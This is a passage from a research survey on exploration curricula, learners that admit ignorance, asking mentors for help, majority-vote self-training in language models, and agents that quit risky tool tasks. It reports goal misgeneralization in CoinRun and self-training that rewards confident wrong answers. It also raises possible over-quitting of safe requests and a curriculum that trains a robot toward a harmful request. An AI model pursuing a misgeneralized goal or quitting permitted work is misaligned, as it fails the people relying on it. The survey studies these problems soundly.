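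The point mazes show most clearly why direction matters. The researchers counted the steps each method needed to reach the target in 10% of attempts, stopping after 50 million. Undirected methods reached this rate in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. A space ten cells wide in every direction has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six, but a direct path between opposite corners of the six-dimensional space passes through fewer than 60.

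The agent needed only a rough sense of direction to solve mazes that the undirected methods could not solve. It could still solve them when the researchers ranked goals by straight-line distance to the target and added random noise to the target's position. Replacing the learned relevance estimate with straight-line distance, or with a value function trained in a similar maze, made exploration only slightly faster.

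The critics' disagreement about the last part of the route, σ(g, g*), had no significant benefit. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced it with σ(s₀, g), which simplifies the score to

αV(s₀, g) + (1 − α)V(g, g*) + βσ(s₀, g).

The tested version therefore uses the critics' disagreement only about whether the robot can reach the practice goal. In the example, the robot would still choose the low shelf, but it would no longer have a reason to practise somewhere just because the critics were unsure what it could reach from there.

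### A bound that assumes a path exists

The paper also proves a limit on the number of episodes N before the agent can achieve the target. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

N ≤ Dd² / (α(1 − 2α)²(1 − α)³κ³),

where D is the length of the shortest route to the target and d is the number of features that describe a goal. The expansion rate κ is how far each success extends the region the agent can reach. Doubling the distance doubles the bound, and halving κ multiplies it by eight. The total size of the goal space doesn't appear. The bound is lowest when α is about 0.1, close to the average in the experiments.

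The proof treats the true values as linear functions of known features and assumes that each episode provides noisy information about them, including V(g, g*), even though the agent hasn't reached g* yet. It also assumes that the agent can achieve any goal close enough to one it has practised with a probability of at least α. At the best setting, that probability could be as low as 10%.

For refusal, the most important assumption is that the goal space contains an optimal path from every goal to the target. This excludes impossible requests, like putting the bottle in the shallow drawer. DISCOVER would never choose that placement for practice, because the robot has never achieved it, but the placement could remain the target forever. The robot would keep practising nearby goals, such as leaning the bottle against the drawer, and engineers couldn't use the theorem to decide when it should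 stop, because they don't know D or κ in advance.

### AdaGoal's limit on distance

*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaGoal, an earlier method with a stopping rule. AdaGoal looks for every goal that the agent can reach within L steps on average. For each goal, it keeps an optimistic estimate D(g) of the distance and a bound E(g) on the error of that estimate. Among the goals with D(g) ≤ L, the agent practises the one with the largest E(g), and it stops when E(g) is at most ε for all of them.

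Suppose the household robot uses L = 20 and ε = 0.5.

| Goal | D(g) | E(g) | True distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table | 6 | 0.4 | 6 to 6.4 | Learned |
| Glass on the high shelf | 12 | 15 | 12 to 27 | Practise |
| Bottle in the shallow drawer | 23 | 40 | At least 23 | Outside the limit |

The robot rules out the bottle because even its optimistic estimate exceeds the limit. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final list contains every goal within L steps and none beyond L + ε. An optimistic estimate above the limit is a much better reason to decline a request than disagreement alone, because it lets the robot distinguish a goal it hasn't learned from one that is out of reach.

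In an environment with S states and A actions, the number of practice steps needed for this guarantee grows as L³SA/ε² when ε is small, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Even with 100 states and five actions, the expression equals 4 million when L = 20 and ε = 1.

The theory also assumes that the agent has a reset action that returns it to the start from any state. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that without one, some environments require exponentially more practice. In their example, the agent occasionally reaches a junction where one unknown action leads to the goal and every other action leads to a trap. If it reaches the junction once in 1,000 tries and needs 2,000 steps on average to leave the trap, a wrong choice adds about two steps to the average distance. That is too much to ignore, but learning the right action takes a very long time.

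With resets, a failed attempt loses only time. A robot that dropped every other glass could still have a short average distance to the high shelf if a new glass appeared after each reset. AdaGoal therefore tests ability, and engineers would have to measure breakage separately.

The neural-network version drops the distance limit, which is the feature most useful for refusal, and measures E(g) by the critics' disagreement. These two changes make it equivalent to VDS. Tarbouriech and colleagues tested it on two simulated arm tasks after greatly enlarging the area from which the robot drew practice goals. In the pushing task, the area was ten times as wide in each direction, so only about 1% of the practice goals fell where they later tested the robot. Choosing goals by disagreement still worked better than choosing them uniformly.

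### When an achieved goal is out of reach

In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about using disagreement to find reachable goals. They point out that critics agree about an impossible goal only after enough failed attempts, and each failure uses up an episode. In their grid worlds, the neural version of AdaGoal kept choosing unreachable goals throughout training.

Choosing only goals the agent has already achieved doesn't completely solve this problem either. In one of the grids, the agent starts each episode in one of several isolated rooms, so a square it has visited from one room may be unreachable from another. The household robot would have a similar problem if it had once put a bowl in an empty drawer and the drawer was now full.

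SUN scores a goal by dividing the estimated chance of reaching it, discounted for the time it takes, by the number of past visits. If the estimate is zero, the score is zero however rare the goal is. SUN also drops a goal during an episode if the goal's value falls below what it was when the agent chose it. DISCOVER and AdaGoal keep the same goal for the whole episode, even if a wrong turn has made it unreachable. SUN's check would be a sensible addition for a robot whose grip on a glass is slipping.

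Across their tasks, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues measured how much of the goal space each method covered, averaged over training. On a scale from 0 to 1, SUN scored 0.860, AdaGoal 0.787 and DISCOVER 0.742. They used DISCOVER without its relevance term because there was no requested goal, so the comparison doesn't show which method would learn to reach the high shelf first.

### The cost of failing half the time

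DISCOVER's experiments used the simulation library described in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024), which reports running millions of training steps in minutes on a single graphics processor. A physical robot that takes ten actions a second would need 58 days of continuous operation to complete 50 million steps, and 28 hours to complete a million. In episodes of 250 steps, a million steps is 4,000 attempts, about 2,000 of which would fail. If one failure in a hundred broke a glass, the robot would break 20 glasses.

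Successful attempts aren't necessarily safe either. After putting the glass on the low shelf, the robot would move its arm at random for the rest of the episode. Random movement is a good way to discover new states in a maze, but near a shelf of glasses it could break them.

The 50% target worked best in simulation, where failures do no harm. A rough calculation suggests that a home robot should use a higher target. The outcome of an attempt provides at most one bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, and 0.47 bits when the chance of success is 90%. To collect 1,000 bits, the robot would need 1,000 attempts with 500 failures at the 50% rate, or about 2,130 attempts with only 213 failures at 90%. The calculation ignores what the robot learns from the movement itself, and easier goals may also extend its abilities more slowly. But the target rate, p*, is easy to change,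 and in DISCOVER's four-legged maze experiments, every target rate tested worked better than a fixed α.

Frequent failures would help calibrate refusal quickly. At the 50% rate, the robot would collect the 19 failures it needs in about 38 attempts. But these failures would come from intermediate goals, so they would provide little information about the high shelf until the robot was practising close to it.

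For a deployed robot, it would be most practical to do most of this practice in a simulator and use the real kitchen mainly to check the result. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already separates practice from use. While collecting data, its agent heads for recently visited states that best match the requested goal, choosing again every 25 steps. At deployment, it drops these waypoints and pursues the requested goal directly. A robot that keeps learning would also need to distinguish practice from use on each attempt, because a person waiting for a glass hasn't agreed to let it experiment.

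### A curriculum for a harmful request

DISCOVER's score has no term for safety. If someone asks for a knife on the low table while a toddler is nearby, a low V(s₀, g*) indicates only that the robot can't put it there yet. DISCOVER would then train the robot to do so, perhaps by having it practise placing the knife on the counter, then on a chair, and finally on the table. If the robot had simply refused because it lacked the ability, it would have remained unable to carry out the request. Training with DISCOVER removes that accidental protection.

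The request therefore needs a separate check before practice begins. Each intermediate goal needs one too, because a harmless request can involve a dangerous step. For example, the edge of the counter might score well as a practice goal for the high shelf if the glass is easy to lift from there. Safety constraints on exploration, such as SOOPER's budget, could then limit what happens during each attempt. GoOSE could also take its proposals from DISCOVER and postpone those it couldn't yet certify.

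These checks can also break the assumption behind DISCOVER's bound. If every route to the high shelf passes through a goal that the safety check rejects, the robot will keep practising at the edge of what it is allowed to do without getting closer to the shelf. Engineers could adapt AdaGoal's limit by having the robot estimate the distance using only permitted goals and movements, and stop practising when even the optimistic estimate is too long. The person could then move the jars or put the glass on the shelf themselves.

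## Asking for help when the agent does not know

When a person puts a wine glass on a high shelf because the robot can't, the person also demonstrates how to do it. DISCOVER does not use such demonstrations, but an agent that asks for help can store them as training data and learn about the unfamiliar goal without attempting it. In principle, this removes the conflict between practicing unfamiliar goals and refusing them. But the agent first has to notice that it needs help, and experiments suggest that this is the hard part.

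### Admitting ignorance a limited number of times

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe learners that may decline to answer. A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner receives inputs one at a time. For each input it must either make a prediction or output "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions are within ε of the correct answers.
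- The number of times it outputs "I don't know" never exceeds a fixed bound.

KWIK allows inputs to arrive in any order, which matters for a robot that practises because its own behaviour affects what it encounters next. A conformal threshold can lose its guarantee when a curriculum changes the mix of goals, but the KWIK conditions hold for any mix, provided the correct rule is among those the learner considers.

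The bound depends on how many candidate rules the learner considers. Suppose a bar has ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. A learner that memorises the outcome for every combination of regulars may have to admit 1,024 times that it does not know before it can predict every evening. Another learner could list the 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and predict only when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome. It has to admit ignorance at most 89 times, because the outcome of each evening it could not predict rules out at least one pair.

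An agent needs more admissions of ignorance when outcomes are random. If the outcome were certain, one admission would be enough to learn whether a wooden ball stays on its shelf. Estimating the probability that it stays to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 admissions under the standard bound ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Forbidding mistakes can also make a learner say "I don't know" very often. Some rules apply only when several yes-or-no conditions all hold. With 40 candidate conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) analyse the options between these extremes in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*.

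### Trying it or asking about it

An agent that admits it doesn't know something still has to choose what to do next. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent is trying to find which of three paths has the lowest cost. It has taken the middle path, which costs 13, and can work out from the costs it observed there that the bottom path costs 14. The top path includes a type of step whose cost it can't determine from the data. A standard regression method might estimate 14 for the top path, and the agent would then stay on the middle path forever. A KWIK learner instead outputs "I don't know" for that step. The agent provisionally assumes that the step costs nothing, tries the top path and finds that it costs only 12.

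An agent that assumes unknown outcomes are good explores when it does not know what will happen. It could ask someone instead. Suppose the household robot's usual route for carrying a glass has a total penalty of 13. The known parts of a new route have a total penalty of 12, and the unknown part, squeezing past the dishwasher, adds either nothing or 30.

| Response to "I don't know" | If the unknown part costs 0 | If the unknown part costs 30 |
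|---|---|---|
| Assume it is free and try it | Pays 12 and keeps the new route | Pays 42 once, then returns to the usual route |
| Assume the worst | Keeps paying 13 | Keeps paying 13 |
| Ask someone who knows | Pays 12 after one question | Pays 13 after one question |

Asking gives an agent the same information as trying, without the risk of a penalty of 42. An agent can also do both. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, builds on KWIK to combine an agent's own exploration with a teacher's demonstrations.

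### Exploration that ends in destruction

A single loss of 42 is tolerable, but some mistakes are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that asymptotic optimality, a standard for learning agents, is incompatible with surviving such mistakes. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap where its actions make no difference also counts as optimal.

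To meet the standard, the agent has to keep trying everything. If it tries some course of action only a finite number of times, there is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every environment can't ignore that possibility. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is at most about 0.7%, and further tries push that towards zero. The agent can escape destruction only by permanently losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities.

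The proof assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. It also gives the agent unlimited time, so it doesn't show how soon the destruction would come. Curricula such as VDS and DISCOVER aren't designed to be optimal in every environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that they would destroy a robot. But it does show that "explore until nothing is left to learn" is a bad design target.

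The result does not apply to an agent that can always recover from its mistakes, as in a simulator that resets, or to one that gives up on asymptotic optimality. In one of the paper's examples, a Bayesian agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or test an action that might give 1. A test at the first step raises its expected value to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, another test would lower it to below 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may miss something better.

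### Letting a mentor explore

A third option is to have someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which either acts on its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer when it expects to gain more information from the mentor. The researchers prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor.

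Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is safe only while exploring, though, and it could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

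*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses those mistaken beliefs. Its agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. In this invented example, the household robot is deciding what to do with the wine glass.

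| Model | Probability | Value of using the high shelf | Value of using the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is firm | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The shelf is slippery | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The shelf is loose | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.8, the first two models are enough and the worst case for the shelf is 0.7, so the robot uses the shelf. With β = 0.95, the third model counts too and the worst case drops to 0.1, so the robot prefers the counter.

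Before acting, the robot decides whether to ask the mentor for help. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks if that estimate exceeds the robot's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. For example, if the estimate is 0.9, the worst-case value is 0.4, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot has a 25% chance of asking.

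Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks with a probability that goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that it probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened. The probability that it avoids doing so is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. While the event hasn't happened, no observation can count against that model. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

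After a hundred nights of putting a tea towel on a cold hob, an agent still has no precedent for putting one on a hot hob. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid doing so or leave the choice to the mentor, even if nobody had listed the event in advance. Skew-Fit's density, GoOSE and SOOPER would all have come to allow it by then. But if w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within 10⁻⁸ of 1, and at that level the agent would also treat many harmless new events as ruinous.

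The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the real world and the mentor's true policy. Protection from a particular catastrophe also depends on a mentor who won't cause it. The agent can do the calculations only when its set of models is very simple.

### Measuring how far the last answer reaches

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distances between situations instead of beliefs about the whole world. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the objective is the product of all the payoffs. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step therefore becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

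Their main assumption is local generalization, which means that advice for one situation works almost as well in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action in that situation. If L is 0.001 per centimetre and the mentor has shown the robot how to place a glass 10 cm along a shelf, placing it at 12 cm adds at most 0.002 to the risk. The algorithm doesn't need the value of L.

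Plaut and colleagues prove that under this assumption alone, in the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough for standard online learning, the agent's query rate and its total extra risk compared with the mentor's can both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

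Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports an extension to environments that the agent's actions can change permanently. That algorithm requires perfect measurements of similarity, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A hot hob and a cold one may look almost the same on the household robot's camera but call for completely different advice. Local generalization holds only if the robot's measure of distance puts them far apart.

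### Questions that come too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether existing detectors prompt an agent to ask for help at the right time. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards. In the video game CoinRun, the agent is supposed to reach a coin, which is always at the far right during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall. The household robot could make a similar mistake if every glass it fetched in training stood at the right end of a shelf.

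The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random positions. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for one step. Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when its choice of action was uncertain. With all five, the agent did better than if it never asked, even when it asked rarely, but most of its questions came after it had reached the wall and found no coin, and few came when it met the coin. Detectors of unusual observations did better, particularly when they used the agent's internal features. But asking at random moments clearly beat the five action-based methods and roughly matched the observation-based ones. The researchers suspect that random questions work well because many come early in the level, before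 the agent has made a mistake.

To find out what was possible, the researchers trained two more methods directly on the test levels, which a real deployment wouldn't allow. Both did far better than random asking. The method that used the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, because it had learned to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. A better threshold wouldn't help a detector that relies on those features.

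In newer experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. The two best methods were asking for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability and asking with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and the detectors of unusual observations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking late may matter less in this version because the mentor can go back for the coin. Plaut cautions that asking with a fixed probability works only because running to the wall is harmless. If pursuing the wrong goal meant breaking a glass, many of the requests would come too late.

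### An answer instead of an attempt

A robot that asks for help would skip the practice attempts that a refusal threshold rules out, but it could ask a person about each one. The answers would provide the missing data, so its uncertainty could fall without it dropping a glass. A person can also supply information that rarity and value disagreement don't contain, such as the fact that the knife should stay off the low table while the toddler is playing there.

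How much the robot learns depends on the kind of help it gets. In the theories above, the mentor chooses an action and the agent carries it out, as if someone were guiding the robot's arm. If the person puts the glass on the shelf by hand, the robot learns where the glass belongs but not whether its gripper can hold it. If the person only gives it permission to go ahead, it learns no skill. The robot would still need some practice, perhaps with a plastic glass.

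The choice of questions matters too. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on predicting people's answers, suggests withholding unreliable predictions and gathering training data instead. It warns that a learner that asks about the most ambiguous cases may ask weird questions rather than informative ones. A robot that took its questions from a value disagreement curriculum could likewise ask about placements nobody would want.

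The CoinRun agents didn't learn from the mentor's answers. Plaut lists such learning as future work and knows of no study that has tried it for goal misgeneralization. So most of the evidence that a mentor's answers can replace dangerous exploration comes from theorems and from Mentee's small grid.

### What the mentor costs and gets wrong

A query rate that falls toward zero may still mean a lot of questions. If the number of questions grows as T^0.9, where T is the number of decisions, the rate goes to zero, but the robot would still ask roughly 250,000 questions in its first million decisions. With √T, it would ask 1,000. Asking once per goal would be much more practical than asking about each movement. People are also slow to answer, so Plaut recommends a fallback policy for the robot to follow while it waits.

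Plaut describes a 2026 result with Sarah Liaw for an agent that has no mentor to ask and must learn when to abstain. The agent acts in situations close to its training unless it has evidence against doing so, and always abstains in very unfamiliar ones. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which wouldn't be true of a robot that chooses its own practice goals.

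Mentors also make mistakes, and the guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor breaks one glass in twenty, a robot that does the same meets the standard. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor might never take certain dangerous sequences of actions, simply because they are complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes them. It is therefore safer for the robot to ask what the mentor would do than to ask the mentor to approve its plan.

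*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods that consult an imperfect expert controller during training. One method did worse than learning without an expert when the expert's performance was already close to what reinforcement learning could achieve alone. Others collapsed when the expert was badly tuned.

But even a mentor who always fails can be useful. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated frozen lake where the expert plans a route without allowing for slippery ice, and never reaches the goal. A learner that followed the route but could deviate from it succeeded in 98.5% of episodes, compared with at most 28% for three other ways of using the expert. The learner had to find out for itself where the expert was wrong, which it could do safely because falling through the ice only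 ended the episode. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theory couldn't discover its mentor's mistakes this way, because it never observes the payoffs.

### Fewer questions without better knowledge

The falling query rate does not by itself show that the robot has learned what it needs to know. In the KWIK framework, the limit on how many times the learner can answer "I don't know" should hold even if the correct rule isn't among those it considers, but its predictions may then be inaccurate.

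Suppose the household robot assumes that exactly one of five shelves is unsafe for glasses. In fact, all five are safe except when the washing machine is spinning. The robot asks about the first four shelves on a quiet afternoon and each time learns that the shelf is safe. It wrongly concludes that the fifth shelf is the unsafe one and never asks about any of them again. That evening, it puts a glass on the first shelf during the spin cycle.

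A steady query rate does not show that an agent is still pursuing the right goal. Trinh and colleagues set their action-based thresholds using the training levels. A threshold chosen to trigger questions on 20% of training steps also triggered them on about 20% of steps after the coin had moved, even though the agent was now pursuing the wrong goal.

Engineers could check for such errors by having the robot ask some questions at random, regardless of its detector's score, and comparing the answers with what it would have done. If 300 random questions reveal no serious error, the engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% for that mix of situations. They would have to draw the sample from people's requests rather than from practice, and repeat the check after each update. If the washing machine is spinning during 5% of requests, about 15 of the 300 questions would come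 while the shelves are shaking.

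## Disagreement among answers in language models that set their own tasks

When no mentor is available, engineers can have a language model answer the same question several times and check whether the answers match. The model generates text partly at random, so ten attempts at one maths problem may give several different answers. As with the robot's goals, that disagreement can be a reason to practise the problem or a reason not to answer it. The conflict is harder to manage in a language model because a model that marks its own work may get no evidence that it failed, unlike a robot that drops a glass.

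### R-Zero's two models

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without human-written problems or answers. It makes two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has four steps.

1. The Challenger trains on a reward for each problem it writes. The Solver, which doesn't change during this step, answers the problem ten times, and the reward is highest when half the answers agree.
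2. The Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The Solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
3. A filter keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on these problems, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The Challenger's reward for a problem x is

r(x) = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

where p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. A problem loses 0.2, for example, if it belongs to a group of near-copies that makes up a fifth of the batch.

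The paper calls p̂ the Solver's "empirical accuracy", but p̂ measures agreement with the majority answer, which nobody has checked. To support their formula, Huang and colleagues cite a lower bound on how much the Solver still has to learn, which is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂) and so highest at one half. The bound concerns the Solver's training reward, which it earns for matching the majority. The Solver therefore has the most room to change when half of its answers agree with the majority, but training may move it towards a wrong answer.

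VDS compares separate critics, whereas R-Zero compares repeated answers from one model. If a question is ambiguous, the Solver's answers may stay evenly split between two readings, and the question would keep earning the full reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to VDS by adding a reward for disagreement among several variants of the Solver.

R-Zero's filter excludes problems from practice when fewer than three answers agree. Huang and colleagues reason that such problems are often ambiguous or badly posed. Switching the filter off lowered the average maths score from 49.07 to 47.35 and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69.

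### Ten answers to one question

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) bases an abstention rule on the same count. The model answers a question k times and abstains if its most common answer appears fewer than τk times, with τ tuned in advance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) has the model judge how similar its answers are and uses conformal prediction to limit the error rate, whereas Seo and colleagues' filter limits the rate of false alarms.

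Suppose someone asks a model how many ways five people can sit in a circle, if rotations don't count as new arrangements. The correct answer is 24. An easy mistake is 120, which counts every arrangement five times. The table shows how R-Zero's reward (without the repetition penalty), its filter, and an abstention rule that requires seven matching answers apply to this question.

| Most common answer | Answers that agree | Practice reward | Kept for practice? | Does the model abstain? |
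|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 24 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | 7 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 120 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 120 | 10 | 0 | No | No |

A problem with five matching answers has the most value for practice, but the rule requires the model to refuse it. If engineers also applied the rule to practice, only problems with exactly seven matching answers would be left.

If all ten answers are 120, neither rule detects any disagreement. The Challenger earns nothing for the problem, the filter discards it, and anyone who asks the model to solve it gets the wrong answer.

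The fourth row is worse for a model that keeps learning, because the label is the wrong answer, 120, and the Solver receives a reward of 1 each time it repeats the mistake. After some practice, eight of its ten answers might be 120, and the model would confidently answer a question it used to abstain from. The household robot could catch such an error by checking its predicted chance of success, but R-Zero has no separate estimate to check.

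### Four rounds of practice

Huang and colleagues tested several models, and the table gives results for one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters. To estimate how many labels were correct, they had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, check samples of the labels.

| Round | Average maths score | Correct labels (GPT-4o) | Correct labels (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | – | – |
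| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. A Solver that practised on problems from an untrained Challenger scored only about 45, so choosing problems by disagreement helped. (The paper also gives the third-round score as 49.12 and 49.93 elsewhere.)

The two judges differ by up to 14 points, so the decline in label quality is more certain than its size. The problems were getting harder, as the first-round Solver correctly answered 59% of the first round's problems but only 47% of the third round's.

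GPT-4o graded only labels that had passed the filter. Those problems all had between three and seven matching answers, yet the share of correct labels fell by 16 points. This suggests that the same level of agreement was weaker evidence of correctness by the third round, and that a threshold tuned before practice would let more errors through afterwards. The effect on users' questions could be smaller, since the Challenger aims for problems that are hard for the Solver.

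Incorrect labels don't fully explain the drop in the fourth round. The smallest model (0.6B) began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with only 48.8% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model's outputs less varied and amplifies its biases. When they used one model for both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round and its score peaked after the first round.

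Later systems have kept R-Zero's basic design. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reuses R-Zero's reward and adds a diagnosis to guide what the Challenger writes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human examples and includes human-written tasks in the practice, so the Solver works with some material it didn't produce.

### When every answer is wrong

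Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that taking more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority of 11 samples is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples only about 2% of the time. The extra samples make the vote settle more reliably on the wrong answer. They conclude that a model generally can't detect this error without outside information.

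In one set of experiments, an existing method that trains on majority votes raised one model's score on a maths benchmark from 74.0% to 79.5%, but lowered a smaller model's score on another from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Their own method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It also saves the model's answers to a question the first time they all agree. If a later majority disagrees, the method trains the model back towards the saved answers. This retraining reduces forgetting, and removing it lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.3% in one test, but it would also protect a unanimous answer of 120.

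Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its default response. A detector based on disagreement scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Self-consistent errors were about as common in large models as in small ones, although the study covered only factual questions and models from 2024.

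Different models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues' best detectors therefore also use the internal features of a second model. A second model is more likely to catch the mistake about the table than another variant of the first model, which may have inherited the mistake.

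A proof checker provides stronger evidence where one is available. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer, which a formal proof must then confirm. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, training penalises the majority answer and rewards promising alternatives, with a correction that grows with the size of the majority. However, the rewards for each question must add up to zero, so if all ten answers were identical and received the same reward, each would receive zero. The model would learn nothing from the question, but the missing proof could still be a reason to abstain.

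### Agents that quit

Agreement is evidence about whether an answer is correct, but an agent with access to email or a bank account can do harm even when its answers agree. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents would quit a task when proceeding might be unsafe.

They tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate 36 sets of tools, including a bank, a smart lock and a medical records system. The users mean no harm, but their requests leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

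Each model attempted the tasks with three versions of the instructions. The standard version didn't mention quitting, and the agent in the Bitcoin example picked the first address and sent the money. The second version said the agent could quit at any time. The agent noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. The third said the agent must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. With these instructions, the agent stopped and asked which address to use.

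Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the standard instructions with the third version for four of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

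Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. With the third version, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open models gained only about 0.15 in safety.

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that helpfulness barely fell because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible, but every test case was designed to be ambiguous and risky, so the study can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent quit a clear, safe request. The safety gain is also partly automatic, because an agent that quits before making any risky tool call gets the full 3 points. Qwen3-32B was also the judge, the tool simulator and one of the models under test.

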